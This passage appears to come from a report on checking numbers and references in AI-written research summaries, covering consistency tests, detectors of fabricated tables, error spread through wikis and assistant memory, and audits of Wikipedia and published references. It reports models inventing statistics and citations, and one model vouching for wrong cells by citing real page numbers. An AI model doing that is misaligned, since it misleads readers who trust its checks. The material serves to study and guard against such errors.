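Another approach is to have a model review a finished table. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, tested this by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table that a person had compiled from ten documents on health and urban planning. They planted 39 errors in it, including wrong publication dates, passages of random text, and swapped rows and columns. Claude found two of them, a wrong date and a passage of random text.

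It missed all the swapped rows and columns, which put the wrong content in 40 cells, and it cited page numbers as evidence that these cells were correct. Such swaps are a form of misattribution.

The model is old, and the researchers deliberately used a simple method, with several documents and many tasks in each prompt. Most of the entries were text passages rather than numbers. The result is weak evidence about current models that check one value at a time, but it is a good reason to test any automatic reviewer with a few planted errors before trusting it.

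### What people catch

People miss invented details too, even in answers about their own work. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked ten scientists to evaluate an assistant's answers about papers the scientists had written. In an earlier phase of the study, the same assistant had cited the nonexistent table 19 and page 13 of a ten-page article. The scientists first commented freely, then worked through a list of possible errors.

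| Type of invented detail | Scientists who mentioned it unprompted | Scientists who identified it with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Authors, dates and other citation details | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Statistics, measurements and other data | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Six of the ten scientists noticed some kind of hallucination without help, but no more than three mentioned any one type. One scientist caught an invented citation detail only because it involved their own name.

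The list helped with citations but not with data. The reason is unclear because Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not count the invented numbers in the answers. Eight scientists also mentioned inaccurate details unprompted, and some of these may have been wrong numbers. The assistant's model is old and fairly small, so its answers probably contained more obvious errors than those of current systems.

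Thorough manual checking is slow. In the contest based on Scopus AI, experts needed an average of seven minutes per claim. At that rate, checking a summary with 20 claims would take more than two hours.

### An order of checks for a reader with little time

No study seems to have tested which order of checks catches the most errors in the least time. The order below puts quick checks first and focuses on numbers that could change a decision.

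1. Pick out the numbers that matter most, usually the main effect size, its confidence interval and the sample size. In a long summary, add a few from the end, where models tend to stray further from the source.

2. Search the paper for each one, trying different forms such as 0.15 and 15%. If a value doesn't appear, try to calculate it from values that do. If that fails, look at the figures and the supplement before treating the number as invented.

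3. For every number the search finds, read the row label, column header, caption and footnotes. Make sure that the group, outcome, time point and unit match the summary.

4. Compare the main results table with the summary to see what the summary leaves out.

5. If there are too many numbers to check by hand, have a model from another developer extract the same values without seeing the summary. Then look up the values on which the two disagree.

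Some tools link each number to a quotation from the paper, which makes the second and third steps faster. The reader still has to open the link, because a model can attach a real page number to a wrong value, as Claude did in the planted-error test. Even an accurate quotation may leave out the column header or the sentence that names the group. In the trial, a link to "30 events" would seem to confirm the summary's error unless the reader also checked which column the number came from.

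## Checking numbers for internal consistency

A reader without access to the paper can still test some of a summary's numbers, because statistics from the same data constrain one another. The size of a group limits which averages are possible, and a p-value follows from the test statistic. Researchers developed several of these checks to find mistakes in human-written papers.

### Averages that cannot occur

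Suppose 25 people rate their pain from 1 to 5, and a summary gives the average as 3.47. The ratings are whole numbers, so their total is a whole number, and the average must be a multiple of 1/25. A total of 86 gives 3.44 and 87 gives 3.48. No total gives 3.47, so either the average or the number of people is wrong.

Brown and Heathers (2017), in *The GRIM Test*, named this check after the "granularity-related inconsistency of means" and tried it on 260 recent psychology articles. Only 71 reported averages it could test. Of those, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible average, and 16 contained several.

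The test works best on small groups. If an average for n people is reported to two decimal places and n is below 100, only n of the 100 values between one whole number and the next are possible. An average picked at random would therefore fail with probability 1 − n/100, which is 75% for 25 people and 20% for 80. With 100 or more people, every two-decimal value is possible, so the test can't rule any out. If each person's score is itself the average of several questions, n has to be multiplied by the number of questions, so 25 people answering four questions each count as 100. The test also doesn't apply to measurements such as weight or blood pressure, which needn't be whole numbers.

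A reader can check a percentage of people against the group size, because the number of people must be whole. In a group of 120, 18 people are 15.0% and 19 are 15.8%, so a summary that reports 15.4% has the wrong percentage or the wrong group size.

A correct average can also fail this check if some people skipped the question. If six of the 25 answers are missing, an average of 3.47 becomes possible, because 66/19 ≈ 3.47.

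A related test, GRIMMER, covers standard deviations. It relies on the fact that the squares of whole numbers also add up to a whole number. For n scores with mean m and standard deviation s, the sum of squares is

(n − 1)s² + nm².

Suppose 25 whole-number ratings have a reported mean of 3.48 and a sample standard deviation of 1.02. The mean is possible, since the ratings could total 87. Before rounding, the standard deviation would have to be between 1.015 and 1.025, which puts the sum of the squared ratings between 327.49 and 327.98. That sum must be a whole number, and there is none in that range, so the standard deviation is impossible.

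### Recomputing p-values

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. For common tests, it can be calculated from the test statistic and its degrees of freedom, which usually depend on the sample size. Papers often print all three numbers, so the program statcheck can look for errors by comparing them. It converts an article to plain text, finds results in the format of the American Psychological Association (APA), recomputes each p-value and compares it with the printed one. In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, Böschen (2024) ran the program on made-up results, including these three.

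| Reported result | Recomputed p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| t(12) = 2.3, p < .05 | 0.040 | Consistent |
| r(12) = .34, p = .56 | 0.234 | Inconsistent |
| F(1, 23) = 4.5, p = .23 | 0.045 | Grossly inconsistent |

An inconsistency is gross if it changes whether the result is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

The program statcheck allows for rounding. For example, it accepts "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05" even though a t of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of 0.055. This is because the unrounded t could have been anywhere from 1.95 to 2.05, which corresponds to p-values from 0.0613 down to 0.0498.

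Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals, all published before language models could have written them. It found 258,105 results in 16,695 of the articles. Of the p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% grossly so. Among articles with readable results, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had a gross one. Gross errors were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among the others (0.97%), so they tended to favor positive findings.

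The 9.7% is probably a little too high. On 49 articles that other researchers had checked by hand, statcheck marked 7.2% of p-values as inconsistent, compared with 4.3% in the manual check. Half of the 22 extra cases were p-values printed as .000, which statcheck counts as errors because a p-value can't be exactly zero. The other half were p-values that the original researchers had properly adjusted for multiple tests.

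The program also missed 32.5% of the results in those 49 articles, mostly because they were in tables or had an extra statistic printed before the p-value. Böschen tried 187 short strings and found that even a semicolon in place of a comma made statcheck skip a result. It also misread statistics with unfamiliar labels. When he labeled made-up results with single letters of the alphabet, it treated 43 of the 52 as chi-square tests.

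Despite these gaps, the program may be useful before publication. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared more than 7,000 articles from two journals that adopted it and two similar journals that didn't. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the journals that adopted it, though they weren't randomly assigned to do so.

Summaries rarely print test statistics in APA style, so statcheck will usually find nothing to check. If a data extraction table lists the test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value in separate columns, a reader can recompute the p-value and compare it with the one listed, as statcheck does.

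### Confidence intervals and event counts

The usual confidence interval for a ratio is symmetrical on the logarithmic scale, so the estimate should be close to the geometric mean of the limits (the square root of their product). In the imaginary heart attack trial, both the true interval and the invented one pass this check, because √(0.35 × 1.02) and √(0.42 × 0.86) are both about 0.60.

The check would have caught the error if the summary had combined the invented lower limit with the real upper one. The geometric mean would then have been √(0.42 × 1.02) ≈ 0.65, too far from 0.60 for rounding to explain. Some statistical methods produce intervals that aren't symmetrical on this scale, so a small mismatch doesn't prove there is an error. An estimate outside its interval is much stronger evidence. *Examination of CIs in health and medical journals from 1976 to 2019*, a study of ratios and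 their intervals, excluded 0.7% of the intervals in abstracts and 0.9% of those in full texts for this reason.

The invented interval doesn't match the event counts, which give an interval of 0.35 to 1.02. The true standard error is 0.269, but the invented interval implies 0.183. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an interval that narrow would require a trial about (0.269/0.183)² ≈ 2.2 times as large.

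A reader doesn't even need the counts, because the summary also gave the total of 240 participants and the two risks, 15% and 25%. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the squared standard error is

0.85/(0.15n₁) + 0.75/(0.25n₂) ≈ 5.67/n₁ + 3/n₂.

With 240 people, the standard error is smallest when about 139 are in the treatment group and 101 in the control group, which gives an interval of 0.36 to 1.01. Every other split gives a wider interval, so no trial of 240 people with these risks could have produced 0.42 to 0.86 by the usual method. Adjusting for age or other characteristics can change the interval somewhat, but it would seldom cut the standard error by a third.

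The same arithmetic makes the 30 events misattributed to the treatment group look doubtful. If 30 events were 15% of that group, it would have had 200 people and the control group only 40. A split this uneven is possible but unusual, and a reader who knows that the groups were the same size can rule it out.

Software can run many of these checks. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to check manuscripts for percentages that don't add up to 100, totals that don't match their parts, and sample sizes that change between sections without explanation. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) uses ordinary code for the arithmetic on patient numbers, and people or models only for questions about the prose. Code is safer for the calculations because a language model can get a sum wrong, but something still has to work out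 which numbers belong together.

### Errors in the paper and consistent inventions

A failed check means there is an error somewhere or the check's assumptions don't hold. It doesn't show which number is wrong. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of "F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001", where the p-value is right and the F statistic should have been 12.03.

A failed check may reflect an error in the paper rather than one by the model. Suppose a model copies 1,000 p-values from psychology papers and garbles 1% of them. If 9.7% were already inconsistent in print, about 97 failures would come from the papers and only about nine from the model garbling a correct result. The next step after a failed check is therefore to look up the number in the paper.

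Failed checks are also weak evidence of misconduct. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* compared 50 retracted trial reports with 50 unretracted ones. It found three or more discrepancies, such as arithmetical errors or contradictory facts, in 70% of the retracted reports, but also in 34% of the unretracted ones.

Passing a check proves even less. The invented interval passed the geometric mean test, and a model could also invent numbers that pass the other checks. If it had added two groups of 259 people with 39 and 65 events, the risks would still round to 15% and 25%, the risk ratio would be 0.60, and the interval would come out at exactly 0.42 to 0.86. The trial would then look both consistent and conclusive. A summary with only a few numbers is even easier to make consistent.

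Misattributed numbers can pass consistency checks because they may all come from one genuine result. One agent reported the SELECT2 trial's in-hospital deaths as deaths within 90 days. The counts still gave a plausible risk ratio and confidence interval, and no calculation on them would have revealed the wrong time point.

### Detecting fabricated tables

Some researchers look for signs of fabrication other than contradictions. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) tried to detect papers with invented results using only the papers' tables. They reasoned that a language model can easily imitate a table's headings and row labels but has more trouble imitating the irregular numbers that real experiments produce.

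To measure this, they ran another language model on two versions of each table, one with the numbers hidden and one with only the digits. For each version they computed the perplexity, which is lower the better the model predicts the text. The mismatch is the perplexity of the digits minus that of the words, on a logarithmic scale. A high mismatch means the numbers are unusual for a table with such conventional wording.

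The main data set contains 1,012 recent natural language processing papers written by people and 976 fabricated by GPT-4o, with 5,284 tables in total. GPT-4o received real abstracts on a related topic and a paper template, and made up the results. Another 197 papers, fabricated by GPT-5.2, were used to test whether the detector would work on output from a model it had not been trained on. Three doctoral students who tried to tell real tables from fabricated ones did only moderately better than chance on a set of 50.

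The detector combines the perplexity measures with the table's structure, such as its number of rows and columns, and with patterns in the numbers. For example, in an average GPT-4o table, 42% of the columns rose or fell without interruption, compared with 19% in tables by people. Huang, Peng and Qu set the detector to flag about 5% of the human papers. In the table below, AUROC is the probability that a random fabricated paper gets a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is chance. GPT-2 was the observer throughout.

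| Features used | Fabricated by | AUROC | Fabricated papers caught | Human papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch only | GPT-4o | 0.637 | 14.4% | 4.4% |
| Structure only | GPT-4o | 0.963 | 85.1% | 4.9% |
| All | GPT-4o | 0.987 | 93.3% | 5.4% |
| All | GPT-5.2 | 0.883 | 21.8% | 5.4% |

The paper presents the mismatch as the detector's key feature, but the mismatch alone caught only one fabricated paper in seven. The shape of the tables worked far better. Every fabricated paper came from the same kind of template, so the detector may have learned partly to recognize the template's tables. That would help explain why it missed nearly four in five of GPT-5.2's papers. Newer models have replaced both generators, so the detector's accuracy on current fabrications is unknown.

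Even a 5% false-positive rate is high if fabrication is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 papers are fabricated by a model like GPT-5.2. The detector would catch about 22 of those 100 papers and flag about 535 genuine ones, so only 4% of the flagged papers would be fabricated. When Huang, Peng and Qu ran the detector on 1,469 papers from a leading conference in the field, it flagged 17 (1.2%). That is fewer than the false-positive rate alone would predict, so the result is no reason to think any of the 17 were fabricated. They recommend the detector only for choosing papers to review by hand.

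TAB-AUDIT was built to detect fabricated papers and would be of little use on summaries. Most summaries have no results table, and one invented interval among correct numbers would hardly change the perplexity. Even in a paper, the detector could miss a single fabricated table because it takes the median of each feature across all tables.

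## How invented numbers persist in notes and shared knowledge bases

A false number does little harm if its only reader soon forgets it, but people often save a model's output in a notebook, a company wiki or an assistant's long-term memory. People or models later consult these stores, called knowledge bases, as sources. A number saved there can easily lose its provenance, the record of which passage, table cell or calculation it came from. A later reader then can't tell whether the number came from a paper or a model made it up.

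### The path of one invented interval

Suppose a reader saves the faulty summary of the imaginary heart attack trial, which includes an invented confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.86. The table shows what happens to the interval in a knowledge base that a model helps maintain.

| Step | What happens | What information is lost | What could stop the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | A reader copies "risk ratio 0.60 (95% CI 0.42 to 0.86)" into a note | The page number, and the fact that a model wrote the line | A rule that every number needs a quotation from the paper |
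| Merging | A model combines several notes into a page on the treatment | Which note each statement came from | A link from each statement to its note |
| Indexing | Software splits the page into passages for searching | The page's date, headings and warnings | A copy of the source and date in every passage |
| Retrieval | An assistant fetches the passage to answer a question | Any conflicting passage that ranked lower in the search | A second search limited to original papers |
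| Reporting | The assistant puts the interval in a report and cites the trial | The fact that the number came from a note | A check of each number against the paper |
| Saving again | A reader saves the report, so the store has two matching entries | The fact that both entries have the same origin | A count of separate origins instead of entries |

After the last step, one mistake looks like two pieces of evidence. In the earlier meta-analysis example, entering the invented interval once gave a pooled risk ratio of 0.76 (95% CI 0.58 to 0.99). If the reviewer mistook the second entry for another trial and included it too, the pooled risk ratio would be 0.70 (95% CI 0.56 to 0.86), which looks even more certain.

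No published study seems to have followed a false number through someone's personal notes. Researchers have tested several steps in this process separately, mostly with other kinds of facts, so the process as a whole is an inference.

### How false numbers add up

Suppose 1% of the numbers that a reader saves are false. That is about the share of outcome entries that models fabricated in the sepsis test by Oami and colleagues. If errors are independent, the probability that 200 saved numbers include at least one false one is

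1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

At a 1% error rate, a store of 2,000 numbers would contain 20 false ones on average. A check that catches 70% of them would leave six, an error rate of about 0.3%. The chance that a set of 200 numbers contains a false one would then fall from 87% to 45%. Both chances would be lower if the errors clustered in a few bad summaries, but the average before checking would still be 20.

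The check also produces false alarms. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 22% of true claims in the test by Aarnes and Setty. At that rate, a checker would flag about 436 of the 1,980 correct numbers along with the 14 false ones. The owner of the notes would have to look up 450 numbers, and might well stop before finishing.

### Notes and wikis that models write

*Memory as Metabolism* (2026) describes a group of designs from April 2026 in which a model compiles a user's material into a personal wiki. An assistant then answers questions from the wiki instead of searching the original documents each time. A mistake made during compilation can therefore affect every later answer on the subject.

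*EvoWiki* (2026) traced 212 errors made by a model that builds a wiki from records of meetings and then answers questions from it. Of these, 115 (54%) arose while the model was building the wiki and 97 while it was reading from it. The percentages for each type of error imply that the building errors were 58 omitted facts, 32 failures to overwrite an old fact and 25 distorted facts. The model invented something while answering in only about 18 cases. Comparing answers with the wiki could catch those cases but would miss the 25 distortions, because the answers would match the wiki.

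Some rules for these wikis make a first mistake harder to remove. The instructions in *Knowledge Compounding* (2026) make the folder of original sources read-only, which protects the papers from the model's edits. But they also require the model to reuse a stored answer when someone repeats a question. If the first answer contained the invented interval, the model would repeat it every time.

A system may also reject the correction. *Memory as Metabolism* proposes protecting entries on which many others depend. A single contradictory entry would be quarantined, while three that arrived together and supported one another could challenge the established view. Under such a rule, a lone entry with the true interval of 0.35 to 1.02 might be quarantined while the false one stayed in place. Three copies of an error could also count as mutual support unless the system recorded that they came from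 the same source. These are possible consequences of a proposed design, not test results.

*Beyond Memory* (2026) describes a wiki maintained by language models that contained two false claims that a system had answered 20 of 20 questions. People corrected the claims. An audit found that only 14 answers in one set and 12 in the other rested on evidence, and further work raised both counts to 18. The wiki keeps the original claims next to the audit so that readers can follow what happened, but a search that returns only the passage with "20 of 20" could reintroduce the error.

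### Long-term memory in assistants

Many assistants save facts from a conversation and retrieve them in later ones. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested six such memory systems on simulated conversations between users and an assistant, averaging about 160,000 tokens per user. GPT-4o, since replaced, wrote the answers from the saved memories and judged the results.

| System | Saved memories that were accurate | Updates made correctly | Answers that were right | Answers with a hallucination |
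|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 59.6% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 15.2% |
| Zep | Not measured | 47.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% |
| Mem0-Graph | 61.9% | 24.5% | 54.7% | 19.3% |
| Supermemory | 60.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% | 22.2% |
| Mem0 | 60.9% | 25.5% | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| Memobase | 32.3% | 5.2% | 35.3% | 30.0% |

Precision was between 86% and 92% for memories about the facts that the systems were supposed to save, so the low accuracy of saved memories doesn't mean that the systems garbled two facts in five. Some of the researchers also developed MemOS, the system with the best answers.

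The updates matter most for false numbers, because correcting a stored number is a kind of update. Nearly all the failed updates were omissions, mostly because the system had never saved the original fact. The systems might therefore do better at correcting a number they have already saved, but Chen and colleagues don't report that rate separately.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, followed single errors through an assistant's memory. They wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns each and planted a false statement about things like a user's plans, preferences and routines in the assistant's third response. For comparison, they ran the same conversations with a correct statement in its place. They kept only the cases in which the error had entered the memory, which left 125 for Qwen2.5 7B and 120 for OLMo 3 7B, both small models.

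One turn later, the error appeared in 58% of Qwen's ordinary answers and 64% of OLMo's, after subtracting the rate in the correct conversations. Twelve turns later, these figures had fallen to 4% and 7%. The error lasted longer in the memory, and a direct question about the fact could still elicit it after it had disappeared from ordinary conversation. A false number may therefore persist after a user stops seeing it in an assistant's answers.

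Whether the error persisted depended largely on how the system stored memories. The error gradually dropped out when the system rewrote one running summary after every turn, but stayed when it stored each exchange as a separate entry. A folder of notes is more like the second system, because an old note stays as it is until someone edits or deletes it.

### Which version a search returns

An assistant that searches a knowledge base may find both a paper and a model's note about it. Many search tools use models called neural retrievers to find passages by meaning. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) cites several studies in which these retrievers ranked model-written passages above human-written ones with a similar meaning. Researchers have proposed that this happens because retrievers favor predictable wording, or because their design resembles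 that of the models that wrote the passages. The paper itself points to training, in which a retriever learns to treat certain features of style as signs of relevance if the two occur together in the examples.

Older tools match keywords instead, and their preferences vary, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

In the trial example, a retriever might well rank the note first even without a preference for model-written text, because the note resembles the user's question more closely than the paper's table does. The note might read "The treatment reduced heart attacks (risk ratio 0.60, 95% CI 0.42 to 0.86)", while the table has only a row of numbers. This is a prediction, since the studies compared passages with the same meaning, not a wrong note with a correct table.

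An assistant may repeat false material that a search returns. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) describes an experiment in which Swedish researchers invented an eye disease and put fake papers about it online. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all presented the disease as real. The papers were deliberate fakes, so the experiment doesn't show how often accidental errors appear in assistants' answers.

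### What repeated rewriting does to a number

A model that maintains a wiki rewrites the same pages many times. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied a similar process by having small models translate short texts from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. One text was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load wrecked a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, it was about a bus that was fined $50,000, and by the fiftieth, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation.

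The figure 50,000 survived every round of translation, but its currency and what it measured both changed early. A search for the number alone would have found it in both the original and the last version. Factual accuracy fell much faster through Thai than through French, and a lower temperature and a stricter prompt slowed the decline. Repeatedly summarizing notes may distort them less than translation does, and both main models are old.

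Newer models also damage documents that they edit repeatedly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and crystallography files. They paired each task with its reverse, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging them. A perfect model would end with the original document, so any difference was damage. The table shows how closely the result matched the original for the three best models, where 100 is a perfect match.

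| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

The damage accumulated more slowly than the first two edits would suggest. If Gemini had kept 96.8% of the remaining content in every pair of edits, it would have ended at about 72 (100 × 0.968¹⁰).

These scores also fall when a model deletes something, so they don't measure the rate of false numbers alone. The edits were also more drastic than adding a line to a note, and newer models have replaced all three. But scores after two edits don't reliably predict later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly equal after two edits (91.5 and 91.1) but ended at 48.3 and 64.1. A user who checks only the first few updates to a wiki could therefore trust it too much. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading,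 writing and running code made their results slightly worse.

### What readers miss

Readers can't rely on style to spot which notes a model wrote. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues showed abstracts of machine learning papers to 69 people, about 71% of whom reported good or in-depth knowledge of language models. They couldn't reliably tell human abstracts from those a model had written or edited, but they were confident in their judgments. They rated human abstracts edited by a model most favorably. The model was the small Llama 3.1 8B, so larger models are probably no easier to recognize. Model-written notes therefore have to be labeled as such when someone saves them, because readers can't reliably identify them later.

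People may also keep using a number after they learn that it is wrong. Psychologists have found that people who accept a correction often still rely on the withdrawn information in later reasoning, which is called the continued influence effect. The classic experiments used short news stories, such as a report on a warehouse fire, so it is uncertain how strong the effect would be for a confidence interval in someone's notes.

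### Audits of Wikipedia

Wikipedia is the best-studied shared knowledge base, because anyone can see its articles, their sources and every past edit. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran two AI detectors on new articles. They set the detectors to flag 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5, and the detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles.

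A later audit by Wiki Education, whose programs bring in about 19% of the new active editors on English Wikipedia, also looked at whether the text was accurate. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that staff ran a detector on 3,078 articles created through its programs since 2022. The detector flagged 178, and staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking them by hand.

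Only 7% of the flagged articles, or about 12, cited a source that didn't exist. But more than two thirds failed verification, meaning they cited a real and relevant source that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence. Such a sentence may still be correct, and Wiki Education didn't count numbers separately from other claims. Still, the result suggests that checking whether the sources existed would have caught few of the problems.

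Such text was hard to remove. When staff proposed deleting articles because of invented content, other editors reversed several of the proposals. The text can also spread. While monitoring drafts in the second half of 2025, Wiki Education found that a few participants had copied AI-written sections from existing articles as a starting point.

#### A false number that can be traced

The closest thing to a documented path for invented numbers from a chatbot to Wikipedia involves article identifiers, not statistics. PubMed, the medical literature database, gives each article a serial number. Polygnotus (2026), in *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited*, explains that ChatGPT tends to add these numbers to Wikipedia text because it has learned what an encyclopedia article looks like. Low serial numbers belong to real papers, so a made-up low number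 can lead to a real article on an unrelated subject.

Polygnotus collected the titles of the articles numbered 1 to 1,000 and searched Wikipedia for them. The list of Chicago's tallest buildings cited a paper on photosynthesis, and an article about a fish cited a 1975 paper on sexual disorders and the sedative lorazepam. The edits don't record how they were written, so the attribution to chatbots rests on this pattern of irrelevant citations. Checking that the cited papers exist would not catch either error.

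### Wikipedia's rules

In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors began allowing suspected AI-written articles to be nominated for speedy deletion. They later added a guideline against using language models to create articles from scratch. On March 20, 2026, they prohibited using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

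The new rule covers existing articles as well as new ones. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, notes that editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. Editors may also still use AI for translation. Since September 2026, the editing software has warned people who paste text containing traces of a chatbot.

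Translation can introduce errors into accurate articles. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes a nonprofit, the Open Knowledge Association, that pays people to translate articles using language models. In a spot check, the Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu found swapped sources and unsourced sentences. One draft cited a page of a book for the origins of a French noble family, but that page didn't mention the family.

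Wikipedia editors responded with a rule for these translators alone. A translator who receives four warnings about unverifiable content within six months is blocked if another example is found. Editors may then delete everything the translator added, without checking each sentence, unless another editor takes responsibility for it. They can do this because Wikipedia records who made each edit. In a personal notebook without such a record, the owner would have to check every note.

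### Errors in official documents

False AI output has also entered government documents. South Africa published a draft AI policy for public comment on April 10, 2026. The Next Web reports that at least six of its 67 academic references didn't exist. The minister responsible for the policy thought the most plausible explanation was that the drafters had used an AI tool without checking the references it produced.

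The OECD's incident monitor describes two more cases, in summaries that it labels as AI-generated. *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (OECD, 2026) describes how false output from Microsoft Copilot entered a British police report. The police report contributed to a decision to ban supporters of the football club Maccabi from a match, and the police chief later apologized. *AI-Generated Government Report Sparks Public Outcry in Poland* (OECD, 2026) describes a largely AI-generated report on Poland's national brand that appeared with numerous errors.

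None of these accounts traces a particular false statistic from a model's output into the document. There seems to be no documented case for a wiki or a company document either. Such cases may be rare, or hard to prove because a saved number seldom comes with a record of the model that produced it.

### Storing the source with each number

A record for the true interval could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
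|---|---|
| Value | 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 1.02 |
| What it measures | Risk ratio for a heart attack, treatment against control |
| Quotation | "risk ratio 0.60 (95% CI 0.35 to 1.02)" |
| Location | Page 6, main results |
| Extracted by | Name and version of the model, with the date |
| Checked by | Name of a person, with the date |
| Used in | Topic page on the treatment; report to the board |

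The quotation would stop the invented interval at the first step, because the paper contains no line with 0.42 and 0.86. A model could also invent the quotation, so ordinary software should search the paper for the exact words. The location helps catch a misattributed number, which the software would find in the paper but under another heading. If someone later discovers that a certain model version or a faulty PDF converter produced many errors, the owner can use the model and date to list every number that came from it.

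Some evidence suggests that such records are practical. EviSearch, the extraction system described earlier, stored a page and a quotation with each value, and a second reading confirmed nearly all the values. Wiki Education now asks contributors whose text the detector flags to quote the source paragraph behind each claim, and staff allow the text only if the contributor can do so. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), the flagged share of student contributions has fallen to just above 10% since peaking in spring 2025. The drop can't be attributed to quoting alone, because the organization also introduced training and automatic emails. It also has no good way to measure how much AI-written text the detector misses.

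### Keeping model text apart from sources

If papers and model-written notes are in separate folders, an assistant can use the notes to find a paper but take numbers only from the paper. The read-only folder in *Knowledge Compounding* makes this possible by protecting the original papers, but the assistant still has to open them.

*Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) goes further, describing a system that repeatedly compares a model-written wiki with its sources. Ordinary code checks for structural errors, while a language model checks for unsupported facts and contradictions between pages. The system records recurring errors and their causes in an "Error Book", adds instructions to later prompts to prevent them, and repairs the affected pages. In the trial example, only the comparison with the source could catch the invented interval. The pages would all contain it, so they wouldn't contradict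 one another.

### Correcting everything that used the number

Correcting the first note leaves the topic page, the report and the second note unchanged. The owner can find them only if the store links each number to every text that uses it. The owner marks the number as withdrawn, follows its links, and repeats the search from each text found. The owner also has to recalculate anything derived from the number, such as a pooled risk ratio.

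For corrections to spread reliably, the store must record nearly every link between documents. Suppose a number passes from a note to a topic page, then to a report, and then to a second note. If the store records each of these three links with a probability of 90%, a correction to the first note reaches the second only 73% of the time (0.9³).

Xiao and colleagues tested what happens when a correction reaches only part of a system. Three turns after planting an error, they restored the memory, the conversation or both to a version without it. In later turns, they asked the assistant directly about the fact and measured how much more often it repeated the error than in clean conversations.

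| What the researchers restored | Remaining error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8% | None |
| Conversation only | 12.9% | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 5.3% | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3% | 98.3% |

The test covered only Qwen2.5 7B, and the researchers had a clean copy of everything, which the owner of a notebook usually doesn't. Regular backups or a version history would provide one. The result is also a reason to start a new conversation after correcting a false number in an assistant's memory, since the old conversation still contains the error.

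Replacing old values explicitly also helps. *EvoWiki* tested systems on questions about records that had changed several times. On the hardest questions, where the records had changed four times, the system that overwrote old facts answered 66.9% correctly, compared with 42.8% for one that searched the original passages. But failures to overwrite still caused 15% of the first system's errors, and the facts came from meetings rather than papers.

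Deleting a false number without leaving a record is risky because a model may save the number again the next time it processes the old summary or the report. A short notice prevents this if it is in the same passage as the number and states that the value is withdrawn, why, and what the correct value is. If the notice is elsewhere on the page, a search may return the number without it.

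## How fabricated references persist in the published literature

A false reference has to get past authors, moderators, reviewers and editors to enter the published literature, so the high fabrication rates in prompted experiments don't show how many invented references reach print. Several audits have now counted them, which makes references the only kind of fabrication that researchers have followed through publication on a large scale.

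### An audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review, and from a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical papers. The preprint servers were arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

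The researchers looked only for references whose titles don't exist. Software searched for each title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and later steps removed false alarms.

| Step | References still without a match |
|---|---|
| Search for the title in the index | 4.9% |
| Remove references to non-academic sources, using GPT-4o mini | 2.33% |
| Correct badly extracted titles and search again | 1.54% |

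A final search in Google Scholar found matches for some of the remaining references. Even before ChatGPT existed, a small share of references failed to match because of garbled formatting or obscure sources. That share held steady until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as the ordinary error rate and count only the excess as hallucinated.

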